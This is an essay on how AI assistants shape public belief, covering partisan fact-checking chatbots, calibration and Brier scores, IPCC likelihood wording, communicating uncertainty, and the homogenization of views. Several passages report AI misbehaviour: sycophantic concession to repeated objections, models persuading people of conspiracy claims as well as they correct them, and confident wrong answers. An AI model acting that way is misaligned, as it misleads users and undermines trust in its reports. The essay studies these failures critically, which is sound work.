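Effect sizes from separate studies are hard to compare. A consensus message raises belief in the facts by about 0.12 standard deviations. In He and colleagues' experiments, a correct fact check changed trust in a headline by about 0.7 to 1 standard deviation, based on a rough conversion of their figures. Few people have firm views about a headline they have just seen, while many have had an opinion on global warming for twenty years. Checking a headline with the chatbot also took a couple of minutes, while reading a consensus message takes a few seconds.

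A tailored answer probably helps someone with a specific objection more than a statement of the consensus does. A person who thinks scientists have overlooked the sun can learn that its output has not risen to match the warming, which they wouldn't learn from the percentage of scientists who agree. For someone who doesn't know what experts think, one sentence may help nearly as much as a tailored answer. The comparison with web search also suggests that information matters more than tailoring, since people learned about as much from search engines as from assistants, even though search engines didn't answer their objections. But people who search choose what to look up, which is a kind of tailoring.

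### Fact checks from a chatbot with the other side's politics

He and colleagues wanted to know whether people accept corrections from an assistant whose politics they don't share. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. They restricted each chatbot to news outlets with the same leaning and told it to reflect that side's principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite fact-checking sites where possible.

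In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with each chatbot, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

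| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. In the first experiment, true headlines that went against the user's politics gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant, but corrections of false headlines worked about equally well from either side. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that conservatives will move to right-leaning assistants and never hear a correction. The right-leaning chatbot caught between 85% and 91% of false headlines, but it had instructions to consult independent fact-checkers, and a developer could omit those instructions.

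Wrong verdicts also persuaded people. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People were harder to convince when a chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because some of those headlines sounded unlikely. The chatbots were right between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline, so on average people ended up better informed.

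On the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that labelled every true headline either true or false would raise average trust in them even if it was right only 51% of the time. People given wrong verdicts would still be misled, and few would have reason to suspect it. He and colleagues measured trust right after each conversation, so they can't tell whether the good effects or the bad ones last longer.

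### Persuading people of false claims

A language model's arguments may be about as persuasive for a falsehood as for the truth. A preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others found that models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". If that holds up, the 2024 experiment showed the power of fluent, specific argument more than the power of evidence. Outside an experiment, true claims keep some advantages, but only with users who check them, because the sources exist and a second assistant will usually give the same answer.

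This seems to conflict with the British experiment, in which instructions to persuade made no difference to what people learned, but the tasks were different. A chatbot can argue for stricter or looser immigration rules without saying anything false, though it would struggle to do the same for a baseless conspiracy theory.

It also makes sycophancy more harmful. If a user who doubts that humans are warming the planet objects three times and the assistant finally concedes, the assistant has endorsed the doubt, and the wrong verdicts on headlines suggest that such an endorsement can influence what users believe. The UNESCO researchers tested models, not the people arguing with them, so their results don't show how much a concession sways someone who had to argue for it. Some users may discount it because they saw how easily the assistant gave in.

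## How sure an assistant should sound

A chatbot's wrong answers can persuade people about as well as its right ones, so users need some sign of which answers to doubt. Often the only sign is the wording. An assistant should sound more certain when it says "Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity" than when it says "Moderate minimum wage increases probably eliminate few jobs", because the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

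### Scoring confidence

An assistant is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it states with 90% confidence turn out true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers usually score stated probabilities with the Brier score. For each claim, they subtract 1 from the stated probability if the claim was true, or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time will score 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

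Suppose an assistant states ten claims with 90% confidence and seven are true. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true claim and 0.9² = 0.81 for each false one, for an average of 0.25. The assistant would have done just as well by saying 50% every time. If it had said 70%, the error would have been 0.09 for each true claim and 0.49 for each false one, for a lower average of 0.21.

If a share q of the claims are true and the assistant gives them all the same probability s, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (s − q)². The second term is zero only when s equals q, so bluffing and excessive hedging both raise the penalty. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) calls a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". An exam that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" isn't proper, because a candidate should always guess.

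Good calibration isn't enough to make an assistant useful. If seven of ten claims were true, an assistant that gave each one 70% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell a user which seven to believe. Conversely, a badly calibrated model's estimates can still be of some use for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time. Still, if we pick one success and one failure at random, there is a 71% chance that the model had given the success the higher estimate.

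### Why the share of experts isn't a probability

A claim that 97% of experts accept isn't necessarily 97% likely to be true. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly its authors word it and how widely other researchers accept it. About 93% of the scientists in one survey agreed that a virus causes Covid-19, but the chance that something else causes it is far below 7%. An assistant that turned "97% of climate scientists agree" into "97% likely" would be suggesting a one in 33 chance that humans aren't warming the planet, and hardly any climate scientist has that much doubt.

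A divided poll is even harder to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 economists think a policy causes job losses and 40 think it doesn't. The 60 might each put the chance of job losses at 55% and the 40 might each put it at 45%, for an average of 51%. Or the 60 might say 95% and the 40 might say 5%, for an average of 59%. A yes-or-no poll gives the same result in both cases, but an assistant should tell the user that economists don't really know in the first case and that they are split into two confident camps in the second.

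An assistant also can't calculate the probability from the split alone, because it depends on how independent the experts' views are, which the poll doesn't measure. If those 100 economists had reached their views independently and each was right 55% of the time, a 60–40 split would make job losses about 98% likely. If they had all read the same few studies, so that their views amounted to five independent opinions split three to two, job losses would be only 55% likely. An assistant should therefore report the share of experts who hold a view without converting it to a probability, and add the experts' own probabilities on the few questions where someone has asked for them, such as the origin of Covid-19.

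### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has separate vocabularies for confidence and probability. Under its 2010 guidelines, authors rate their confidence in a finding by the quantity and quality of the evidence and by how far researchers agree. *ClimateX* (2023) lists the five levels, from "very low" to "very high". They have no percentages attached, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance.

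The likelihood scale does have percentages:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales measure different things. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can be very confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius as the "likely" range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, with high confidence. The evidence for that range is good, but the chance that the true figure lies outside it could be as high as one in three. An assistant that leaves out the word "likely" presents the ends of the range as firm limits.

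Even when an assistant keeps a report's original wording, such as "very likely", readers differ considerably in what they take it to mean. In a study published in 2014 and covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% infers a 30% chance of error, when the IPCC meant at most 10%. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and an assistant can easily do the same by writing "very likely (at least a 90% chance)".

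Models can misjudge these labels too. *ClimateX* collected IPCC sentences with their confidence levels to test whether a model could identify the experts' confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on these statements and found that longer reasoning worsened their calibration. When an assistant has the IPCC report available, it should copy the label instead of estimating its own.

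### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Whether users trust an assistant less when it admits doubt depends a good deal on how it does so. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some people read a single figure, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

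Across all four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since people have just learned that it is less exact than it looked. Giving a range, when one exists, avoids the extra loss caused by the vague sentence.

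One of the experiments used immigration figures to see whether politics changed the response. People who disliked immigration trusted the official number less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them the same way it affected everyone else. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test in which 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

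Doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, and they barely noticed words like "estimated" and "around" as signs of doubt. An assistant should therefore explain what a range implies. If the estimated fall in unemployment is 116,000 but the range runs from 17,000 to 215,000, it can say that unemployment probably fell but that the fall may have been very small.

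Later work broadly agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for Covid-19. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study, adding a range to forecasts of deaths also had minimal effect on trust. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths said they trusted scientists less, so these findings may not hold everywhere.

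Disagreement among experts damages trust more than stating a margin of error does. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists, especially when researchers or their findings contradicted each other. It also reports that stating a margin of error mostly has neutral or positive effects on credibility. In three small experiments, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that people kept more trust in a scientist when the critic lacked relevant expertise. An assistant that mentions a dissenter should therefore state that person's field.

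An assistant still has to mention real disagreement, such as economists' disagreement over the minimum wage. It shouldn't describe this as uncertainty they all share just to protect economists' reputation or its own.

False certainty may also do more damage to trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports an experiment with announcements about a Covid-19 vaccine, some confident and some openly uncertain. When people then learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had been told, those who had received the uncertain announcement lost less trust in the government's representative. An assistant that had called the laboratory theory of Covid-19 baseless in 2020 would have risked the same greater loss of trust as the confident announcer.

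General disclaimers are a poor substitute for stating doubt about a particular claim. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about the risks of using AI for health information made people trust language models less, but left them just as confident in their own decisions about when to rely on one. More detailed signals can also mislead. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty once for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers.

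### How assistants express confidence now

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that leading models "continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

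Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes gave old figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These answers would have been right in another year or another country, but they lacked a caveat saying so. Without one, a user in Scotland can't tell from a fluent paragraph that the rule it describes is English.

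In a few cases the answers were also clearly inconsistent. Inconsistency limits how sure an assistant should sound. If it gives one answer on five days of the week and an incompatible one on the other two, and the facts haven't changed, it was right on at most five of the seven days, so it shouldn't have sounded more than about 70% sure on any of them. Consistent answers aren't necessarily right, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake every day.

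Another complaint, made by McNeil (2026) in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, is that assistants almost never say "we don't know", even though much of medicine is uncertain. In a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, only about one in ten of 1,567 treatments had high-certainty evidence for their main outcome. The evidence was of low certainty for 34% and very low certainty for 24%. McNeil also cites a study in which five chatbots received 50 health questions and declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* appears to describe the same study.

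The two refusals are weaker evidence than they seem about whether assistants admit ignorance. Every question in that study had a clear answer, so "we don't know" would have been a mistake all 250 times, and the researchers had worded each question to nudge the chatbot towards a wrong answer. A better test would ask about treatments with very low-certainty evidence and count how many answers mentioned that uncertainty. It would be more convincing if it were independent, because McNeil founded Metafact, a site that checks health claims. The study does show that chatbots did worst on topics with patchy research and a lot of online discussion. About a quarter of their answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots in the study date from 2025.

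Research suggests that a model's confident wording says something about whether its answer is right, but not enough to rely on. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 15% of the answers GPT-4o worded as nearly certain were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For two Llama models the figures were 39% and 49%, and their strongly worded answers were no more accurate than their cautious ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models put their confidence at 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. All these models are old by now, but the mathematics study from November 2026 suggests that newer models are still overconfident.

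Models also hedge too much. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted phrases of "performed" hesitation, which don't reflect real grounds for doubt, and found about twice as many in model-written texts as in human ones. Models can be both overconfident and too hesitant if they hedge out of habit. An answer can open with "it's important to note that this is a complex topic" and then state a shaky number without qualification. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

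A model may already have information about how strong the evidence for a claim is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers can read the strength of medical evidence from a model's internal activity, but not from the grades the model states. Part of the job is then to make what a model writes reflect what it has learned. Summaries need particular care because models can change the certainty of a sentence while rewriting it, as *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes. A summary can turn a paper's statement that a wage increase "may" have reduced employment into a finding that it did, while keeping every name and number correct.

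### Testing calibration when the question never resolves

Developers can't calculate a Brier score without a known outcome, and many political questions, such as whether New Jersey's minimum wage increase reduced employment, will never have one. They have to test an assistant on similar questions that did resolve and hope that it is equally well calibrated on the unresolved ones.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* shows how to do this without waiting years. A model must predict, as of July 1, 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the first quarter's 0.6%. The statistics office published that estimate on August 13. The question's date must fall after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the data may include the answer.

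This precaution makes a large difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models with the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 568 questions, the models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18, while the people scored 0.084. On 414 questions that the paper labels "clean", presumably because the models couldn't have seen the answers, the models' scores worsened to between 0.21 and 0.25, while the people scored 0.100. The weakest model did barely better than forecasting 50% every time. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

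A few outcomes show little about how good a forecaster is. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 American presidential election. Three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 on the national result. A 50% forecast gets about that score whoever wins, so the score can't show whether 50% was a sensible forecast. In the seven closest states, the betting site Polymarket scored 0.167, better than the 0.213 scored by *The Economist*'s model. But Donald Trump won all seven, and polling errors tend to run the same way across states, so the seven results were closer to one test than to seven.

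A developer needs many questions, even if they are unrelated. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will get four or more out of 20 wrong about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 out of 20 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. A score of 160 out of 200 would be strong evidence.

The harder problem is choosing test questions that are similar enough to the disputed ones. A model might forecast growth figures well and still be overconfident about why wages rose, because judging causes is a different skill from spotting trends. Questions about the results of randomised trials and attempts to repeat published studies are closer to the disputed ones. A developer can also test what an assistant says about expert opinion. For example, a developer can check the claim "Most economists expect small job losses" against the next survey of economists, even if the size of the losses is never settled.

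### Whether both sides' unwelcome findings get the same hedging

An assistant can be well calibrated overall and still be unfair. Suppose it states 100 claims with 80% confidence and 80 are true, so its calibration looks perfect. If 45 of the 50 claims unwelcome to the left are true, but only 35 of the 50 unwelcome to the right are, it was 10 points too hesitant about the first group and 10 points too sure about the second. Developers should score the two groups separately, which few tests do.

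Most existing tests don't measure whether an assistant sounds as sure as the evidence warrants. The Just Facts test that Issues & Insights published counted wrong choices on multiple-choice questions, so an assistant could have passed even if it heavily qualified half its correct answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a model compare answers on paired left-wing and right-wing topics and score any difference in treatment. That would catch uneven hedging, but it would also penalise an assistant for sounding surer about one topic because the evidence for it was better.

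The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Germany. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT rejected statements about the right-wing party AfD disproportionately often, even when it lacked the knowledge to judge them, which is unjustified confidence in one direction. But it also checked facts more often for parties at both ends of the spectrum, and the paper leaves open whether it was biased against the AfD or was copying people's habit of challenging controversial claims.

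The result can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models changed their answers much more for a conservative questioner than for a progressive one. Its explanation is that models already assume an unidentified questioner leans left, so a progressive cue adds little information. If hedging works the same way, an auditor who asks only without signaling a political identity will measure how much models hedge with someone they presume is liberal.

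A fair test would pair findings that have similar support, one unwelcome to each side. For example, the human cause of recent warming could be paired with the safety of genetically modified food. People from both parties would read the assistant's answer on each finding and say how likely they now thought the claim was. That way, the testers wouldn't have to decide in advance how much doubt a phrase like "evidence suggests" conveys. If the evidence justified 99% for warming and 97% for modified food, and readers came away with 98% and 85%, the assistant would be underselling the finding that the left dislikes by 12 points and the other by only one. Readers' own politics would affect their estimates, so each side would also need a comparison group who hadn't seen the answer. People would argue over the choice of pairs, so a developer would do better to have critics from both sides choose them.

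## Whether one common answer makes public belief too uniform

If assistants stated every finding with the right confidence, people who asked about the same subject would end up believing much the same thing. More than a billion people now use these systems, so public opinion could become much less varied. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid contributing to a homogenization of views, meaning that people's beliefs or ways of reasoning become less varied because they draw on the same source. How much harm this does depends on which beliefs or ways of reasoning become uniform.

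### Settled facts, open questions and ways of reasoning

Very little is lost if nearly everyone believes that humans are the main cause of recent warming, or that the genetically modified food now on sale is as safe as other food. Most people already agree that the Earth is round, and this does not harm public debate. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on how language models narrow the range of topics, accepts that similar outputs are not a problem in themselves.

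Uniform belief about an open question is more dangerous. If every assistant told people that moderate minimum wage increases eliminate almost no jobs, the public would be confident about something economists still dispute. Every state might then raise its minimum at about the same time, and if the answer was wrong, they would all make the same mistake. Economists would also find the mistake harder to detect, because no state would be left to serve as a comparison, as Pennsylvania did for New Jersey.

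People who disagree can also come to reason alike. If assistants taught everyone to judge minimum wages by comparing neighbouring places, supporters and opponents would share that method's blind spots. People can also come to ask the same questions. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites research on "agenda-setting", in which the most accessible information influences which issues the public considers important. If an assistant always discusses the minimum wage in terms of jobs, its users may rarely think about prices or poverty. This is probably the hardest loss to notice, because two sides can argue vigorously while both overlook the same issue.

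### Mill's case for keeping false opinions in circulation

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for letting people defend opinions that almost everyone else rejects. A rejected opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. If it is false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice", with little idea of the reasons for it. In time they may also forget what it means and repeat it without it affecting how they think or act.

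Mill was mainly arguing against silencing people, and an assistant that says the sun did not cause recent warming silences nobody. But Mill feared "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open conflict between parts of it. A popular assistant could suppress an opinion this way by never mentioning it. In early 2020, leaving the lab-leak theory out of an answer about the origin of Covid-19 would have been a serious fault, because the theory might have been true.

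On a settled question, Mill's worry about prejudice matters more. Someone who has learned only that 97% of scientists agree can't answer a neighbour who blames the sun for global warming. Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, and he welcomed this, but he wanted teachers to make up for the lack of opponents by making pupils feel the force of the objections. An assistant can do this very well, since a user can ask for the sceptics' best argument and get both it and the reply within a minute.

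Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn. He thought it benefited "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", and someone who asks an assistant a question in private is often closer to that bystander than to a debater. So Mill's argument is a good reason for an assistant to explain a false opinion fairly and say why experts reject it, but it does not require giving the opinion half of every answer.

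### How sharing results can lose a better theory

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how a group of researchers can abandon a true theory even though each reasons sensibly. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works with the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

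The new treatment is better, but both researchers get discouraging results. A discouraging result has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four are below 50%, so they all use the old treatment. Further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

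If the most hopeful researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have dropped to about 56%. They would have kept testing the new treatment, and later results could have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Groups in which researchers saw only their two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which they saw everyone's results, but took much longer. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg repeated the simulation with ten researchers and found that showing each only two neighbours' results raised the success rate from 89% to 97%.

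These figures depend on a very hard problem, where the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner tested easier problems in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016). In groups of six, the advantage of sharing less shrank to about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and nearly disappeared at 53%. They think it is bad advice to tell real scientists to communicate less, because scientists seldom know how hard their problem is and have better ways to keep exploring. They do accept that some temporary variety of opinion helps. Zollman's review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), agrees that variety helps with hard problems and makes little difference with easy ones. Several experiments have also found that groups of people solving puzzles can do better when limits are placed on what they share.

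The cause of recent warming is now more like an easy problem, since many kinds of evidence point strongly the same way, while the minimum wage is more like a hard one, because the effects of moderate increases are small and the comparisons are noisy. If every economist started from the same assistant's summary of the literature, an unlucky run of studies could lead them all to abandon a good idea at once. Most users don't run studies, so uniform belief among them directly prevents less evidence from being gathered. The danger Zollman describes applies mainly to researchers and to the officials whose policies researchers later compare.

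The theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers is a popular example of one abandoned too early, but the history may be more complicated. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines whether one influential study was the main reason doctors gave up on the theory.

### When three sources repeat one model

Suppose a reader checks a yes-or-no claim in three sources, each of which is wrong 5% of the time. If the sources' mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three took their answer from the same model, they are wrong together once in 20 cases, and the reader sees three matching answers just as before.

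Even occasional copying makes a shared error much more likely. If each of the three sources has a 5% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that they used the same model but they are otherwise independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about one in 200. That is some 40 times the risk with independent sources.

Readers can't easily tell when a writer has copied an assistant's answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates assistants that look up documents they wrote themselves, describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without its help. Software for detecting AI text would not flag the article, because a person wrote every word, even though the list came from ChatGPT. Journalists copied from the same few sources long before chatbots, but an assistant makes such articles much easier to produce.

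Experts can lose their independence in the same way. They already read each other's work, and if they also consult the same assistants, their agreement will be weaker evidence than the same level of agreement was before. Zollman's review describes a simple version of the problem, which economists call an information cascade. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has already heard three people say "red". Those announcements outweigh the draw, so the fourth person says "red" too, and so does everyone afterwards. A hundred people may end up agreeing because of the first one or two draws.

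An assistant that reports expert opinion could start a similar process without saying anything false. Suppose 60 of 100 economists think a policy reduces employment, and the assistant accurately reports this. Each year, a tenth of the economists still outside the majority, who are busy with other subjects, ask the assistant and adopt the majority view. After five years the minority has fallen from 40 to about 24, so the assistant can now report 76% agreement, although nobody has done a new study.

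### Models of knowledge collapse and lock-in

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information people have and of what they think is worth looking for. Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped spread of points, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 people can pay for a point from the whole spread, pay less for an AI-supplied point from near the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent points. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes the existing range of ideas is the full range.

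Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as ordinary research, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Cheaper AI widened the gap less when people quickly noticed that rare ideas had become valuable, and very little when the AI omitted only the most extreme ideas.

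The simulation shows what follows if AI leaves out rare ideas, but it assumes that AI does this. It also treats every rare idea as part of the truth. Some rare ideas about the climate are wrong, and public knowledge would improve if fewer people believed them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which accurate AI advice can reduce what people collectively know. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case may learn something that helps other doctors. If AI supplies the answer, the patient benefits but shared knowledge doesn't grow. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reduces this to an equation. The stock of general knowledge settles at G = λe/δ, where e is the effort people make, λ is the amount each unit of effort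 adds, and δ is the share of knowledge lost each year. Halving people's effort therefore halves the stock in the long run. The fall could be larger, because general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so people may make even less effort as it shrinks.

In this model, collapse happens only if AI is very accurate and people sharply reduce their effort when they have it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how large that reduction is. The best evidence they cite is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have stopped reasoning in public or moved to private channels that researchers can't see.

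The effect of a common answer also depends on whether people can reject it when it's wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying may leave a population no better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when people could copy from an AI system, but disappeared when they could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. A voter who copies a wrong belief about the minimum wage may never find out it's wrong, whereas a programmer finds out at once when copied code doesn't run.

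*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how a whole population could become stuck with a false belief. Users tell an assistant what they think, developers train the next version on those conversations, and the assistant then repeats the users' opinions to them. Users take this as independent confirmation, so they count their own opinion twice and become more confident. The next version learns from that increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

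In the mathematical version, one assistant talks to N − 1 users. It counts each user's stated certainty at a fraction λ₁ of its value, and each user counts the assistant's at a fraction λ₂. Each time certainty passes from the users to the assistant and back, the total is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is above 1, the repeated certainty grows faster than the evidence people gather for themselves, and the group is sure to settle on a wrong answer. This happens with 100 users and both fractions at 0.2, since 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If both fractions are 0.05, the number is 0.25 and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

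If an assistant with a billion users adds up their certainty, this formula implies that even slight trust would cause lock-in. If it averages their opinions instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the number is λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the assistant more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop also work against lock-in. An assistant that learns about warming from satellite records, rather than mainly from users' approval, has such a source.

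They also had 100 simulated people, all played by a small GPT model, repeatedly consult an authority that had secretly learned its opinions from them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions drifted to one end of the range. But copies of a single model may agree much more quickly than people do.

### Measurements of real models and users

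Models' answers are not obviously becoming less varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 kinds of request about 155 topics, with and without web search, and grouped the 70 million claims in the answers by meaning. They scored each model by its effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims give a score of 4, but if one claim makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

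The diversity of claims in models' answers rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Gemma 3. Yet every model's answers were less diverse than a simple collection of up to 40 Google results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Models gave more diverse answers when they could look up documents, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On country-specific topics, answers often resembled the English Wikipedia article more than the one in the local language.

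A high diversity score isn't always good, since a model could raise its score by sometimes falsely blaming the sun for global warming. Wright and colleagues say that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy, which they did not measure. Their score also combines many answers to many requests, whereas a single user reads one answer and someone using search seldom reads 40 pages.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among those who used GPT-4, but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards around the dates when new versions arrived, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures moved in the predicted direction, but only two of the changes were statistically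 significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. What people type is weak evidence of what they believe, because someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets will mention fewer political ideas without having changed their mind about any.

### Rival assistants for rival camps

Public belief could also become too divided. If conservatives relied on one assistant and liberals on another, the two groups might hear different facts about vaccines, crime or the climate. This is plausible, since most people chose the chatbot that shared their politics when He and colleagues let them pick. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites earlier warnings about such "epistemic fragmentation".

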